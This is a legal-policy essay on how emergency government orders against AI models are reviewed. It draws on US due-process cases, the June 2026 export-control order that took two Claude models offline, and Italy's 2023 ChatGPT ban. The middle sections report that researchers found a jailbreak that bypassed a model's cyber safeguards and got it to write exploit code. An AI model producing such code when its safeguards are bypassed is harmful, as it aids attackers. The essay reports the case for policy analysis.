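# After-the-fact review of emergency government orders against AI systems

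## Acting first and being reviewed afterwards

An emergency order is a binding government instruction that takes effect before the affected party gets a hearing. Health inspectors use such orders against spoiled food, and bank regulators use them against bank officers facing criminal charges. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used one to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw two of its Claude models. In after-the-fact review, which lawyers also call ex post review, someone who can end or change an order examines it once it is in force.

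Governments act first and review later because a hearing with notice, evidence and lawyers takes weeks, while a company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off in hours. If the model is helping someone build a weapon, the harm may happen before the hearing ends. But officials working from a few days' evidence will sometimes be wrong. When they wrongly order a shutdown, the developer loses income, and people who had built the model into their work lose it overnight.

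Review afterwards limits how long such a mistake lasts. It probably also affects which orders officials issue, since an official who expects to defend an order before a judge next week has a reason not to issue it on weak grounds. Without that expectation, officials may gradually start using the power where the danger is smaller, less certain or less urgent than lawmakers intended.

### Hosted models and released models

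Whether an order can switch a model off depends on who holds its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, because anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. A hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers, where users send their requests, so an order to the developer is enough to end the service. With a released model, the developer has published the weights for download. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal limits on restricting AI in the United States, point out that weights are software, which people can copy and distribute at will. An order could still make the developer take down its download page, and it might reach the big cloud companies that run copies for customers, but someone set on misusing the model would keep using a private copy.

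Mark and Scher retell a case that shows how quickly a legal order becomes pointless once the material is public. In 1979 a federal court stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article that supposedly contained the recipe for a hydrogen bomb. A newspaper then published a letter on the bomb's development, and the government dropped its case. To be useful, government action on a publicly released model would likewise have to come before its release. That means some form of licensing, which raises constitutional problems of its own.

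### The parts of an emergency power

Eight parts are enough to describe almost any power of this kind. The law on suspending officers of federally insured banks, which the U.S. Supreme Court considered in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), has all eight.

| Part | What it settles | Example: suspending a bank officer |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The facts the law requires before an order, and how strongly officials must show them | A formal charge for a serious crime of dishonesty, plus a finding that the officer's staying may threaten depositors or public confidence |
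| Decision-maker | Who issues the order | The federal agency that supervises the bank |
| Review deadline | When a hearing or decision must take place | A hearing within 30 days of the officer's request, a decision within 60 days after that |
| Reviewer | Who can end or change the order | Members or employees of the same agency |
| Evidence the reviewer sees | What each side may put forward | Written material and oral argument; live testimony only if the agency allows it |
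| Default outcome | What happens if the reviewer does nothing by the deadline | The suspension continues |
| Remedy for a wrong order | What the affected party gets back | The agency lifts the suspension; the provision mentions no compensation |
| Expiry | When the order ends without anyone ending it | When the criminal case is finally over, appeals included |

It is easy to overlook the default outcome, which is what happens to an order if the reviewer does not rule. If the order lapses, the government has to prepare its case in time. If the order continues, delay greatly harms the other side but not the government. Expiry dates are vulnerable to serial renewal, in which officials issue a new short order each time the last one runs out, so that a temporary measure becomes a lasting one.

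The expiry of an order is also different from the expiry of the power to issue orders. A judge reviewing a shutdown decides whether the evidence showed that the particular model was dangerous enough to justify it. The legislature decides whether officials should have the power at all, and a sunset clause prompts it to reconsider that question by ending the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

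Without such a date, correction may have to wait for a lawsuit. The bank law Congress passed in 1966 gave regulators the power to suspend a bank officer without a hearing before or after the suspension. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) suspended the president of an Illinois bank in 1974, and he sued. A court agreed in 1976 that the Constitution entitled him to a prompt hearing after the suspension, and Congress added one to the law in 1978.

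### When the government may act before a hearing

The US Constitution forbids the government to take life, liberty or property without due process of law. The Fifth Amendment binds the federal government and the Fourteenth binds the states. Due process usually requires notice and some kind of hearing before the government acts. Mark and Scher give the example of *Bell v. Burson* (1971), in which Georgia suspended the licence of any uninsured driver who had an accident and did not put up money to cover a possible claim. The Supreme Court held that Georgia had to hold a hearing before the suspension, even though the state wanted to protect accident victims from being left with judgments they could not collect.

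Emergencies are an exception to the rule that a hearing comes first. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), which upheld the power to seize and destroy unfit food without a prior hearing. In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold storage warehouse, saying the meat had gone bad. The company replied that the poultry was wholesome and would keep for another three months, which left ample time for a hearing. When the company refused to hand over the barrels, the city stopped its entire business, including about two million dollars' worth of stored goods.

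The inspectors' finding did not bind the owner, however. The owner could sue afterwards, and the officials would then have to convince a jury that the food really had been unfit. The Court also called the stoppage of the whole warehouse "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", although the company's lawyer had chosen not to press that point. Both points apply fairly well to AI. An order against one model resembles the seizure of the barrels, while an order against everything its developer sells resembles the closing of the warehouse. A model is the easier case in one respect, because a reviewer can still test it after its developer has switched it off, whereas the company complained that destroying the poultry would destroy its evidence.

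By 1950 the same reasoning also applied to vitamins. Federal officials seized shipments of Nutrilite eleven times between September and December 1948. They objected to a sales booklet for the supplement, which was made of alfalfa, watercress, parsley and synthetic vitamins, though nobody claimed that the product was harmful. An early version of the booklet, *How to Get Well and Stay Well*, said that Nutrilite cured or greatly helped hay fever, deafness, lack of ambition and dozens of other troubles. The law allowed repeated seizures without a hearing when officials had probable cause to believe that a wrongly labelled product was dangerous to health, or that its label was fraudulent or would mislead buyers to their injury.

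In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry, Inc.* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed all eleven seizures to stand. The Court held that where only property is at stake, a hearing and a judicial decision "at some stage" are enough, and the distributor would get both in the lawsuits that followed the seizures. Justice Jackson dissented. The trial court had found, on a 1,500-page record, that the government brought many actions in scattered places to harass the distributor and damage its business before any court could try the issues. The majority did not discuss those findings.

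This is a fairly clear example of expansion to weaker cases. The majority defended it by arguing that the statute treated all three grounds alike, so a judge who could halt seizures of harmless vitamins could also halt seizures of poison, and the public would lose the speedy protection Congress intended. That argument holds for the statute as written, but Congress caused the difficulty by joining danger to health and misleading labels with an "or" in the trigger. A trigger limited to danger would have left the vitamins to ordinary lawsuits without slowing seizures of dangerous products.

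The modern test for how much process the government owes comes from a benefits case. Eldridge had received Social Security disability payments since 1968. The government stopped them after a review of his condition that began in 1972, and the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) whether he should have had an evidentiary hearing first. It said no. Ballotpedia's *Mathews v. Eldridge* quotes the three factors that courts have weighed ever since:

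- the private interest that the government's action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure produces a mistake, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the extra safeguards.

According to the Social Security Administration's summary, the burden of holding hearings in advance outweighed the benefit in Eldridge's case. This conclusion was easier to justify because people who won their later hearing received every missed payment, as *Mathews v. Eldridge* records.

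A model shutdown puts large interests on both sides of this test, so much depends on the risk of a mistake. That risk appears higher for AI than in the older cases. An inspector can open a barrel of poultry and smell it, but two competent teams can test the same model and disagree about how much it would help someone make a pathogen. A mistaken shutdown is also harder to make up for. The state could compensate a developer for lost sales if a law provided for it, but it could not undo the three weeks users spent without a tool they relied on.

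Mark and Scher are still fairly confident that a court would let the government end a model's licence before the developer has been fully heard, provided there is evidence of an impending emergency. They reason that uncontrollable AI is far more dangerous than diseased food. The evidence matters more than this comparison, which addresses how bad the harm would be but not how good the grounds are for expecting it from a particular model. The U.S. Supreme Court considers both, and in *Mallen* it required an important government interest together with "substantial assurance" that the action is not baseless.

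### How soon the hearing must come

The Court has had to decide how long a government that acts first may postpone the hearing. In June 1976 a harness-racing horse called Be Alert finished second at Monticello Raceway in New York and then failed a drug test. Its trainer, John Barchi, said he knew nothing about the drug, and two lie-detector tests supported him. The racing authorities suspended him for 15 days. State law entitled him to a hearing but didn't say when it had to be held. The racing board then had up to 30 days after the hearing to decide, and the suspension stayed in force in the meantime.

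In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the suspension without a prior hearing because the test result was enough to establish probable cause, but it rejected the arrangements for the later hearing. The board had twice as long to decide as the suspension lasted, so a trainer could easily serve the whole suspension before the state had to prove anything. The Court held that once a suspension has begun, the hearing must go forward and finish "without appreciable delay". It saw no good reason for the state to want a delay.

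In *Mallen*, by contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that allowed up to 90 days between a suspended bank officer's request for a hearing and the decision. In December 1986 a grand jury indicted the president of a small Iowa bank for making false statements, and the FDIC suspended him the next month in an ex parte order, issued without hearing his side. He asked for an immediate hearing. The agency scheduled one for 19 days later, but he sued before it took place, arguing that the 90-day limit was too long. The Court considered the harm the delay causes the private party, the government's reason for the delay, and the likelihood that the interim decision was mistaken. The indictment was nearly decisive on the last point, because an independent body had already found probable cause to believe he had committed a crime. The Court added that a suspended officer also has an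 interest in a decision made without "excessive haste".

A ninety-day wait is therefore not acceptable in every case. The FDIC could rely on a grand jury and the racing board on a laboratory, but an agency that orders a model offline based on its own reading of its own evidence has no comparable outside support, so a long wait is harder to defend. Developers also replace their models quickly, so a three-month suspension could use up much of a model's commercial life. The developer, much like Barchi, would then have served most of the penalty by the time it won.

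### The stricter rule for speech

The *Ewing* rule that a hearing "at some stage" is enough applies only where property alone is at stake. The rules are much stricter when the government stops speech. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. A Baltimore exhibitor named Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without doing so, and the state convicted him, although it conceded that the film would have passed. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction because of the licensing procedure. In the only reported case that indicated how long court review took, an exhibitor had waited four months for a first ruling and six for final vindication.

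The Court allowed film licensing to continue under certain conditions. The censor must prove that the film falls outside constitutional protection. Within a short period fixed in advance, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court to stop the showing. Any restraint before the court rules may only preserve the status quo, for the shortest fixed period compatible with a sound decision, and the final ruling must come promptly. The Court cited as a model a New York procedure for obscene books, which provided for a hearing one day after the two sides had set out their positions and a decision within two days of the hearing.

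The procedure required by *Freedman* differs from the bank law in nearly every part. A suspended bank officer has to ask for a hearing, gets it from the agency that suspended him, and stays suspended while he waits. Under *Freedman*, the government has to start the case and prove it to a judge, and it cannot win by letting time pass. The Court reasoned that because a censor's business is to censor, a censor is likely to care less about free expression than a court would. Maryland's record supported this, since the state's highest court had overturned the board's disapproval in every reported case. Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, would have allowed no film censorship, however quick the review.

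Freedman needed permission before he showed anything, whereas a shutdown order applies to a model that is already in use. The order may still be a prior restraint. Mark and Scher quote a 1993 Supreme Court definition that covers orders forbidding communications before they take place, and an order to switch off a model forbids its future answers. Much therefore depends on whether a model's answers are speech. When Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, the Supreme Court had never ruled on that question, or on whether software is speech.

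Mark and Scher expect speech protection to differ by layer. Training algorithms are probably protected, because engineers write, read and argue about them. Weights probably are not, because they are instructions to a machine and no one discusses them number by number. Outputs probably are protected, both as the speech of the person using the tool and because the Constitution protects listeners, including Americans who receive foreign propaganda. Mark and Scher doubt that courts will treat the model itself as a speaker. The main objection is that expression requires control, and users have less and less control over what a capable system produces. Burning a flag is expression, for example, but dropping one into a fire by accident is not. Mark and Scher answer that people are still speaking when they use an unpredictable tool. That is persuasive for someone drafting a letter with a chatbot,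 but less so for an agent that works for hours with nobody reading what it writes.

The government could also argue that its order is neutral about content, since the *Freedman* safeguards do not apply to content-neutral rules. Mark and Scher report that courts have often upheld limits on software because the limits concerned what the code does. An order against a model that breaks into computer systems might count as neutral on that reasoning. That argument is weaker for a model that explains how to make a bioweapon, because the danger lies in what the text says. If the order is not neutral, the government would have to show that it serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn.

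Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume that the protection exists and to write safeguards into any licensing law from the start: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and the burden of proof on the government. An emergency order against one named model, outside any licensing scheme, would be more open to legal challenge than a licence refusal. They warn that outright prohibitions come close to the kind of restraint courts permit only to prevent "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, a test the government failed in 1971 when it tried to keep the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers. If a court decided that a model's answers are speech, the 90-day internal agency review that was sufficient for a bank president would probably fail.

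## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

The June 2026 order that took two of Anthropic's Claude models offline relied on export control law, which gives a company much less review than banking law gives a suspended bank officer.

### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners, who were to use it to defend computer systems. By Friday the government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards, that worked on Fable 5. These dates come from *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published at the end of the affair.

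At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a government licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bloomberg report carried in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

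Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it responded to the export order by turning both models off for everyone worldwide, including Americans. It left its other models running. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, put the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions.

Two weeks of daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again and restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could also use it. Fable 5 remained offline. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's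 Mythos*. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

### How one letter could do this

The 12 June letter was an is-informed letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, uses such letters to tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a named item or activity. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular customers, and has often followed them with public rules. The June letter was unusual because it applied to every foreign national.

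Lutnick relied on one regulation and one statute, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. The regulation, 15 CFR 744.22(b), lets officials require a licence by individual notice when they see an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence services in China, Russia, Venezuela or a few other countries. Officials review these licence applications with a presumption of denial, according to the text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, so the requirement came close to a ban. But the regulation concerns a short list of countries, and the letter also covered Canadians and Germans. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis, but knew of no precedent for basing a worldwide licence requirement on such a finding.

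The statute was section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets the Commerce Secretary control emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and it expressly permits interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required", which fits an is-informed letter well. But according to the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817*, the power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and subsection (a) calls for an interagency process with a public comment period.

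In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether that process had taken place. They cited the wrong paragraph, but the requirement is real. Fable 5 was three days old when the order arrived, so a public consultation that named it is very unlikely to have happened. Commerce might answer that it had earlier identified a broader class of technology. If it had not, the interim power arguably had nothing to apply to.

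The Secretary also may not use section 4817 to control anything described in section 1702(b), which exempts "informational materials" from economic sanctions. The subsection Lutnick cited refers to this exemption directly, although Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as a limit that sanctions law has and the export regulations lack. No court has settled whether a model or its answers count as informational material, but a challenger can cite the exemption as a specific prohibition, which matters a good deal in this area of law.

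It is also unclear whether anyone had exported anything. A Fable 5 user typed a question and received an answer, while the weights never left the servers. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, published three days after the order, worked through what Commerce might have been trying to control:

- **The weights.** These fit export law best, but for a hosted model a control on them would reach hardly anyone except Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.
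- **Dangerous answers.** The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks, so some answers might qualify.
- **All access to the running model.** This is the hardest to justify, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend them that far, which suggests that its members thought the existing law fell short.

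The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, named the models themselves and not any category of answer. Commerce's best argument is probably that a rival can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained of Chinese companies doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay counters with a comparison to ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's human-readable source code can count as an export, but giving them the machine-readable version does not, even though a patient engineer could reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing the machine-readable version an export, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chat session one.

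Rozenshtein still called the legal framework "facially plausible", meaning it would not fail at first glance. That seems right for the order as a whole, though it looks weaker the more closely one reads it against the cited texts.

### The review that remained

A company harmed by a federal agency's order would normally challenge it under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions, which lets a court set aside arbitrary ones. The U.S. Code's *Sec. 4821* (2024) exempts export controls from most of that law. With two exceptions, officials' actions under the 2018 act are "not subject to" the sections on public comment and formal hearings, or to sections 701 to 706, which provide for court review. A judge therefore could not apply the usual test of whether Lutnick had acted reasonably on the evidence he had.

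Anthropic could still have appealed within the department. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, a company has 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary who heads the bureau. The Under Secretary can refuse an oral hearing and has to decide only within "a reasonable time". The order stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary grants a stay. The company gets a written decision with reasons, and that decision is final. Anthropic's appeal would have gone to a subordinate of the man who signed the order. Its published timeline includes no appeal, and the controls ended less than halfway through the filing period.

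A company can also still argue in court that officials acted ultra vires, or beyond their legal powers. A Chinese textile maker tried this after Commerce put it on a list of restricted foreign companies in 2020 over alleged forced labour, which it denied. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit considered the argument despite the exemption, but upheld the refusal of a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the listing while the case went on.

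Such claims are hard to win, because a challenger must show that officials plainly exceeded what the law allows, not just that they misjudged the facts. A claim of this kind would have suited the question of whether a chat session is an export fairly well, but not the main dispute, which was over how dangerous the jailbreak was. A challenger could also have brought a constitutional claim, including the free speech argument that Mark and Scher consider likely to protect a model's outputs. In any of these cases, the government could have shown classified evidence to the judge alone.

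One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued over the order. The American legal technology company, which has employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion alleged that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic was not a party. When asked about the case, it pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly, according to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion filed, so there was little left for a court to block.

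Anthropic's absence is understandable, because a developer in daily talks with the department that controls its main product has strong reasons not to sue that department. A customer has less to lose by suing but knows much less about the model and what officials had seen.

Congress had little basis for reviewing the order. The four House members asked Lutnick twelve questions, including what evidence he had, who could lift the restriction and by what criteria, and requested answers by 26 June. The statute requires only a report to certain committees at least every 180 days, which is ten times as long as the order lasted.

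### Two accounts of the danger

The government's case against Anthropic came mostly from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a "cyber weapon" usable. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company to cooperate. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* repeats that remark.

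Lutnick's letter cited a somewhat different danger, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The two concerns are compatible, since foreign spies would presumably want a hacking tool with its safeguards off, but Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses he meant. Officials also had a concern unrelated to the jailbreak of Fable 5. According to Semafor, they worried that Mythos 5 had reached partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company.

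Anthropic replied on the evening of the order that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. It said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Nobody, it said, had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic doubted that any company could prevent every narrow jailbreak, so it argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

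In its 30 June account, Anthropic added that Amazon's researchers had in one case got Fable 5 to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. The first statement had left this out. Anthropic had since given the same task to at least eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could do it.

This comparison is the strongest evidence either side made public, because it is specific and other people can repeat it. But Anthropic ran it itself, and matching what Amazon's researchers reported does not show how far a determined attacker could have gone with the same bypass. Security professionals still sided with Anthropic in an open letter, which had more than 80 signatures by Spencer Fane's count and more than 100 by the Atlantic Council's. The government published no opposing technical evidence.

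It is harder to judge whether Anthropic refused to help. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) points out that officials presented their evidence orally and that the public accounts conflict. A dated written request to fix the flaw would have settled the question.

Rozenshtein relays reports that the government had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in court with Anthropic over the company's designation as a supply-chain risk, publicly celebrated the order. This does not prove that the officials who wrote the order had a bad motive, but if they were worried about a capability that several models share, they needed to explain why they acted against only one developer.

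### The parts this order had

Of the eight parts of an emergency power, the order clearly established who could issue it and what happened by default. Most of the others were weak or missing.

| Part | The order of 12 June |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An "unacceptable risk" of diversion to certain foreign military intelligence services, with no stated standard of proof |
| Decision-maker | The Commerce Secretary |
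| Review deadline | None; an internal appeal takes "a reasonable time" |
| Reviewer | An under secretary in the same department; a court only on legal limits |
| Evidence the reviewer sees | The company's written statement and the department's own files; an oral hearing is optional |
| Default outcome | The order continues |
| Remedy for a wrong order | Reversal or modification; the appeal rules mention no compensation |
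| Expiry | None |

The order lacked a deadline, the same defect that won the horse trainer Barchi his case. It also had no counterpart to the grand jury in *Mallen*. Amazon's report was outside evidence of a flaw, but nobody outside the executive branch decided whether that evidence met a legal standard.

The trigger was also a poor fit for the concern. The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, whether weaker models could do the same thing, and whether a narrower fix would be enough. Because the regulation's test was about foreign military intelligence, a reviewer applying it faithfully might never have considered those questions.

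### An end without a finding

When Lutnick withdrew the order, he referred to his bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The published wording, including the word "now", does not settle whether Anthropic had removed a serious danger or there had never been much of one.

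In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests, and it blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old safeguards did. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the only public source for their verdict, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old ones deserved that description, it is hard to see why the same department had needed the model offline within 90 minutes.

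Anthropic also promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity, according to Spencer Fane's account of the withdrawal letter. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic therefore had new obligations, although no independent body had found that it did anything wrong.

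An order with no end date makes this kind of bargain likely. Anthropic lost money and customers each day the models were offline, while the government could wait, so the company had a strong reason to settle whether or not the order was justified. Rozenshtein saw some pressure on the government too, because a long ban might have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. That may explain why the talks took weeks rather than months. Customers such as Legion took no part in the talks.

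### Defenders and critics

The administration defended the intervention by pointing to its speed. Commerce spokesman Benno Kass told Semafor that officials had worked diligently for two weeks to protect both security and American leadership in AI. Defences from outside the government were partial. Mayer Brown wrote that the department saw a significant national security threat, used the tools it had, and could still publish a narrower control later. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a hostile account from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

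The best argument for the order is that officials had no better tool, because Congress had given nobody a power designed for shutting down a dangerous model. Just Security, which criticised the order, made a similar point, writing that Commerce may have only one-off private directives to use unless the government considers broader safety rules. This argument justifies the use of export law better than it justifies how officials used it. Export law did not stop Lutnick from giving written reasons, setting an end date or explaining what would get the order lifted.

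The critics want different things. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to the power itself. In *The Fable Fiasco*, it argues that all software has flaws that need patching, so a government that can pull a model over any flaw has a kill switch for the whole industry. The EFF, a civil liberties group, compares the order with the old export restrictions on encryption and considers export controls unusually easy to abuse, but it allows that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules.

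Others accept that the government needs some such power but criticize how it prepared to use it. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approach "almost vibes-based", in comments reproduced by PYMNTS. Khan said officials had been dismissive of AI risks and so had never hired the experts for this work. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, noted that there was no trusted process for evaluating models and there were no proportionate remedies. In this case, a proportionate remedy might have been an order to block the reported technique within a few days, which is roughly what Anthropic ended up doing.

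The Atlantic Council made the most concrete proposal for reform. CAISI would evaluate models, and the export bureau could restrict one only on CAISI's written finding. For an emergency order against a widely used product, officials would have to find broad, ongoing harm, send that finding to congressional committees within 48 hours, and let the order expire after 30 days unless they had new evidence. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the Fable 5 order, which lasted only 18 days, though it might have strengthened Anthropic's bargaining position in the talks. The written finding would probably have made more difference, because officials would have had to make a claim that others could check.

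### Whether the practice spread

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It set up a "voluntary framework" under which developers would let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Lawfare reported that the White House called off a planned signing ceremony after phone calls from Sacks and others, and that one worry at the time was that voluntary review would become licensing. The final text disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Just Security, a president could not have created such a requirement without a statute.

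The Center for American Progress argues that licensing arrived anyway. Its main evidence is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI launched the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said it did so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration cleared a wide launch on 8 July. Lee (2026) argues in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the GPT-5.6 episode showed Anthropic was not a special case.

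The evidence supports part of this claim. Government approval before release extended to a second company, OpenAI, within two weeks, but through a request rather than an emergency order. OpenAI described the request as a short-term step while officials worked out a repeatable process. Such requests may also be older than the June order. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* discusses what appears to be an earlier White House intervention over Mythos, which Anthropic could in theory have ignored. The order probably changed what developers risked by refusing, since after 12 June they all knew that the government could take a model offline the same evening. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note, which is a reasonable guess, though OpenAI mentioned no threat in its statement.

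If the guess is correct, this is an unusual kind of expansion to weaker cases. Officials justified the Fable 5 order by citing a reported jailbreak. When OpenAI explained why it was holding back GPT-5.6, it mentioned no flaw and said only that it had shown the government what the model could do. Review is also harder to get than it was for Anthropic, because the 45-day period for an export control appeal runs from the date on a written notice, and a company that agrees to a request may never receive one.

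The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask what was in it. Without the text, a developer cannot tell which findings would lead officials to ask for a delay, and nobody outside the talks can check whether officials apply the same test to Anthropic and OpenAI.

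## Italy's ban on ChatGPT and Europe's urgent procedures

Three years before the June 2026 order against the two Claude models, Italy ordered OpenAI's ChatGPT offline. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Article 58 of the GDPR lets national authorities ban a company from processing personal data. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so such a ban closes the service in the authority's country.

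### An order that needed ratifying

Pasquale Stanzione, the Garante's president, signed the order on 30 March 2023, and it took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. Garante Privacy's *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023), an unofficial English translation, gives his grounds. According to the order, OpenAI did not tell people what it did with their data and had no proper legal basis for collecting data to train its models. The order also states that ChatGPT's information about people was sometimes wrong, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms set a minimum of 13.

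The Garante had opened its inquiry because of a bug that, ten days before Stanzione's order, showed some users the titles of other people's chats and may also have exposed names, email addresses and partial card details. This account comes from Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which the authority later fined OpenAI. Stanzione's order did not list the bug among its grounds. The problems it listed had existed since ChatGPT's launch four months before, and he did not explain why they had become too urgent to wait for a board meeting.

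The president needed that urgency because the Garante normally acts through its board. Its internal rules let the president act alone only when there is no time to convene the other members. The board must then ratify the order at its next meeting, within 30 days. Otherwise, the order loses its effect from the day the president adopted it. Under the US export rules, by contrast, an order continues until someone ends it.

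The board ratified the ban on 8 April, nine days after Stanzione signed it. By then its members had met OpenAI's leadership by video call and received two letters from the company, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). Ratification was a quick check on a president acting alone, but it was not independent review, because Stanzione chairs the board and the same authority was investigating OpenAI.

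### What OpenAI had to do

OpenAI had blocked Italian users itself after receiving the order, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes, and it asked the Garante to lift the ban. On 11 April the board set nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April, and the ban would stop applying once it did:

- publish a notice explaining how it used people's data for training;
- let people object to its use of data it had obtained from others;
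- let people have false information about them corrected, or deleted if correction was technically impossible;
- show users the privacy notice before they signed up;
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training;
- let users object to training on their own chats;
- ask every user in Italy for their age.

The other two conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had to submit a plan for proper age verification by 31 May and run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May.

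On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy the same day, 29 days after the order. Some of the changes were modest. New users entered a date of birth, but a child could enter a false one. OpenAI said it was still researching how to correct false information, and offered a form and an email address in the meantime.

If those changes were enough to end the ban, the Garante could perhaps have ordered them with a short deadline and left the service running. But OpenAI's executives might not have joined a video call within six days if their product had still been online. The ban was effective as pressure, although the Garante had justified it in the order on different grounds, that the processing had to stop at once.

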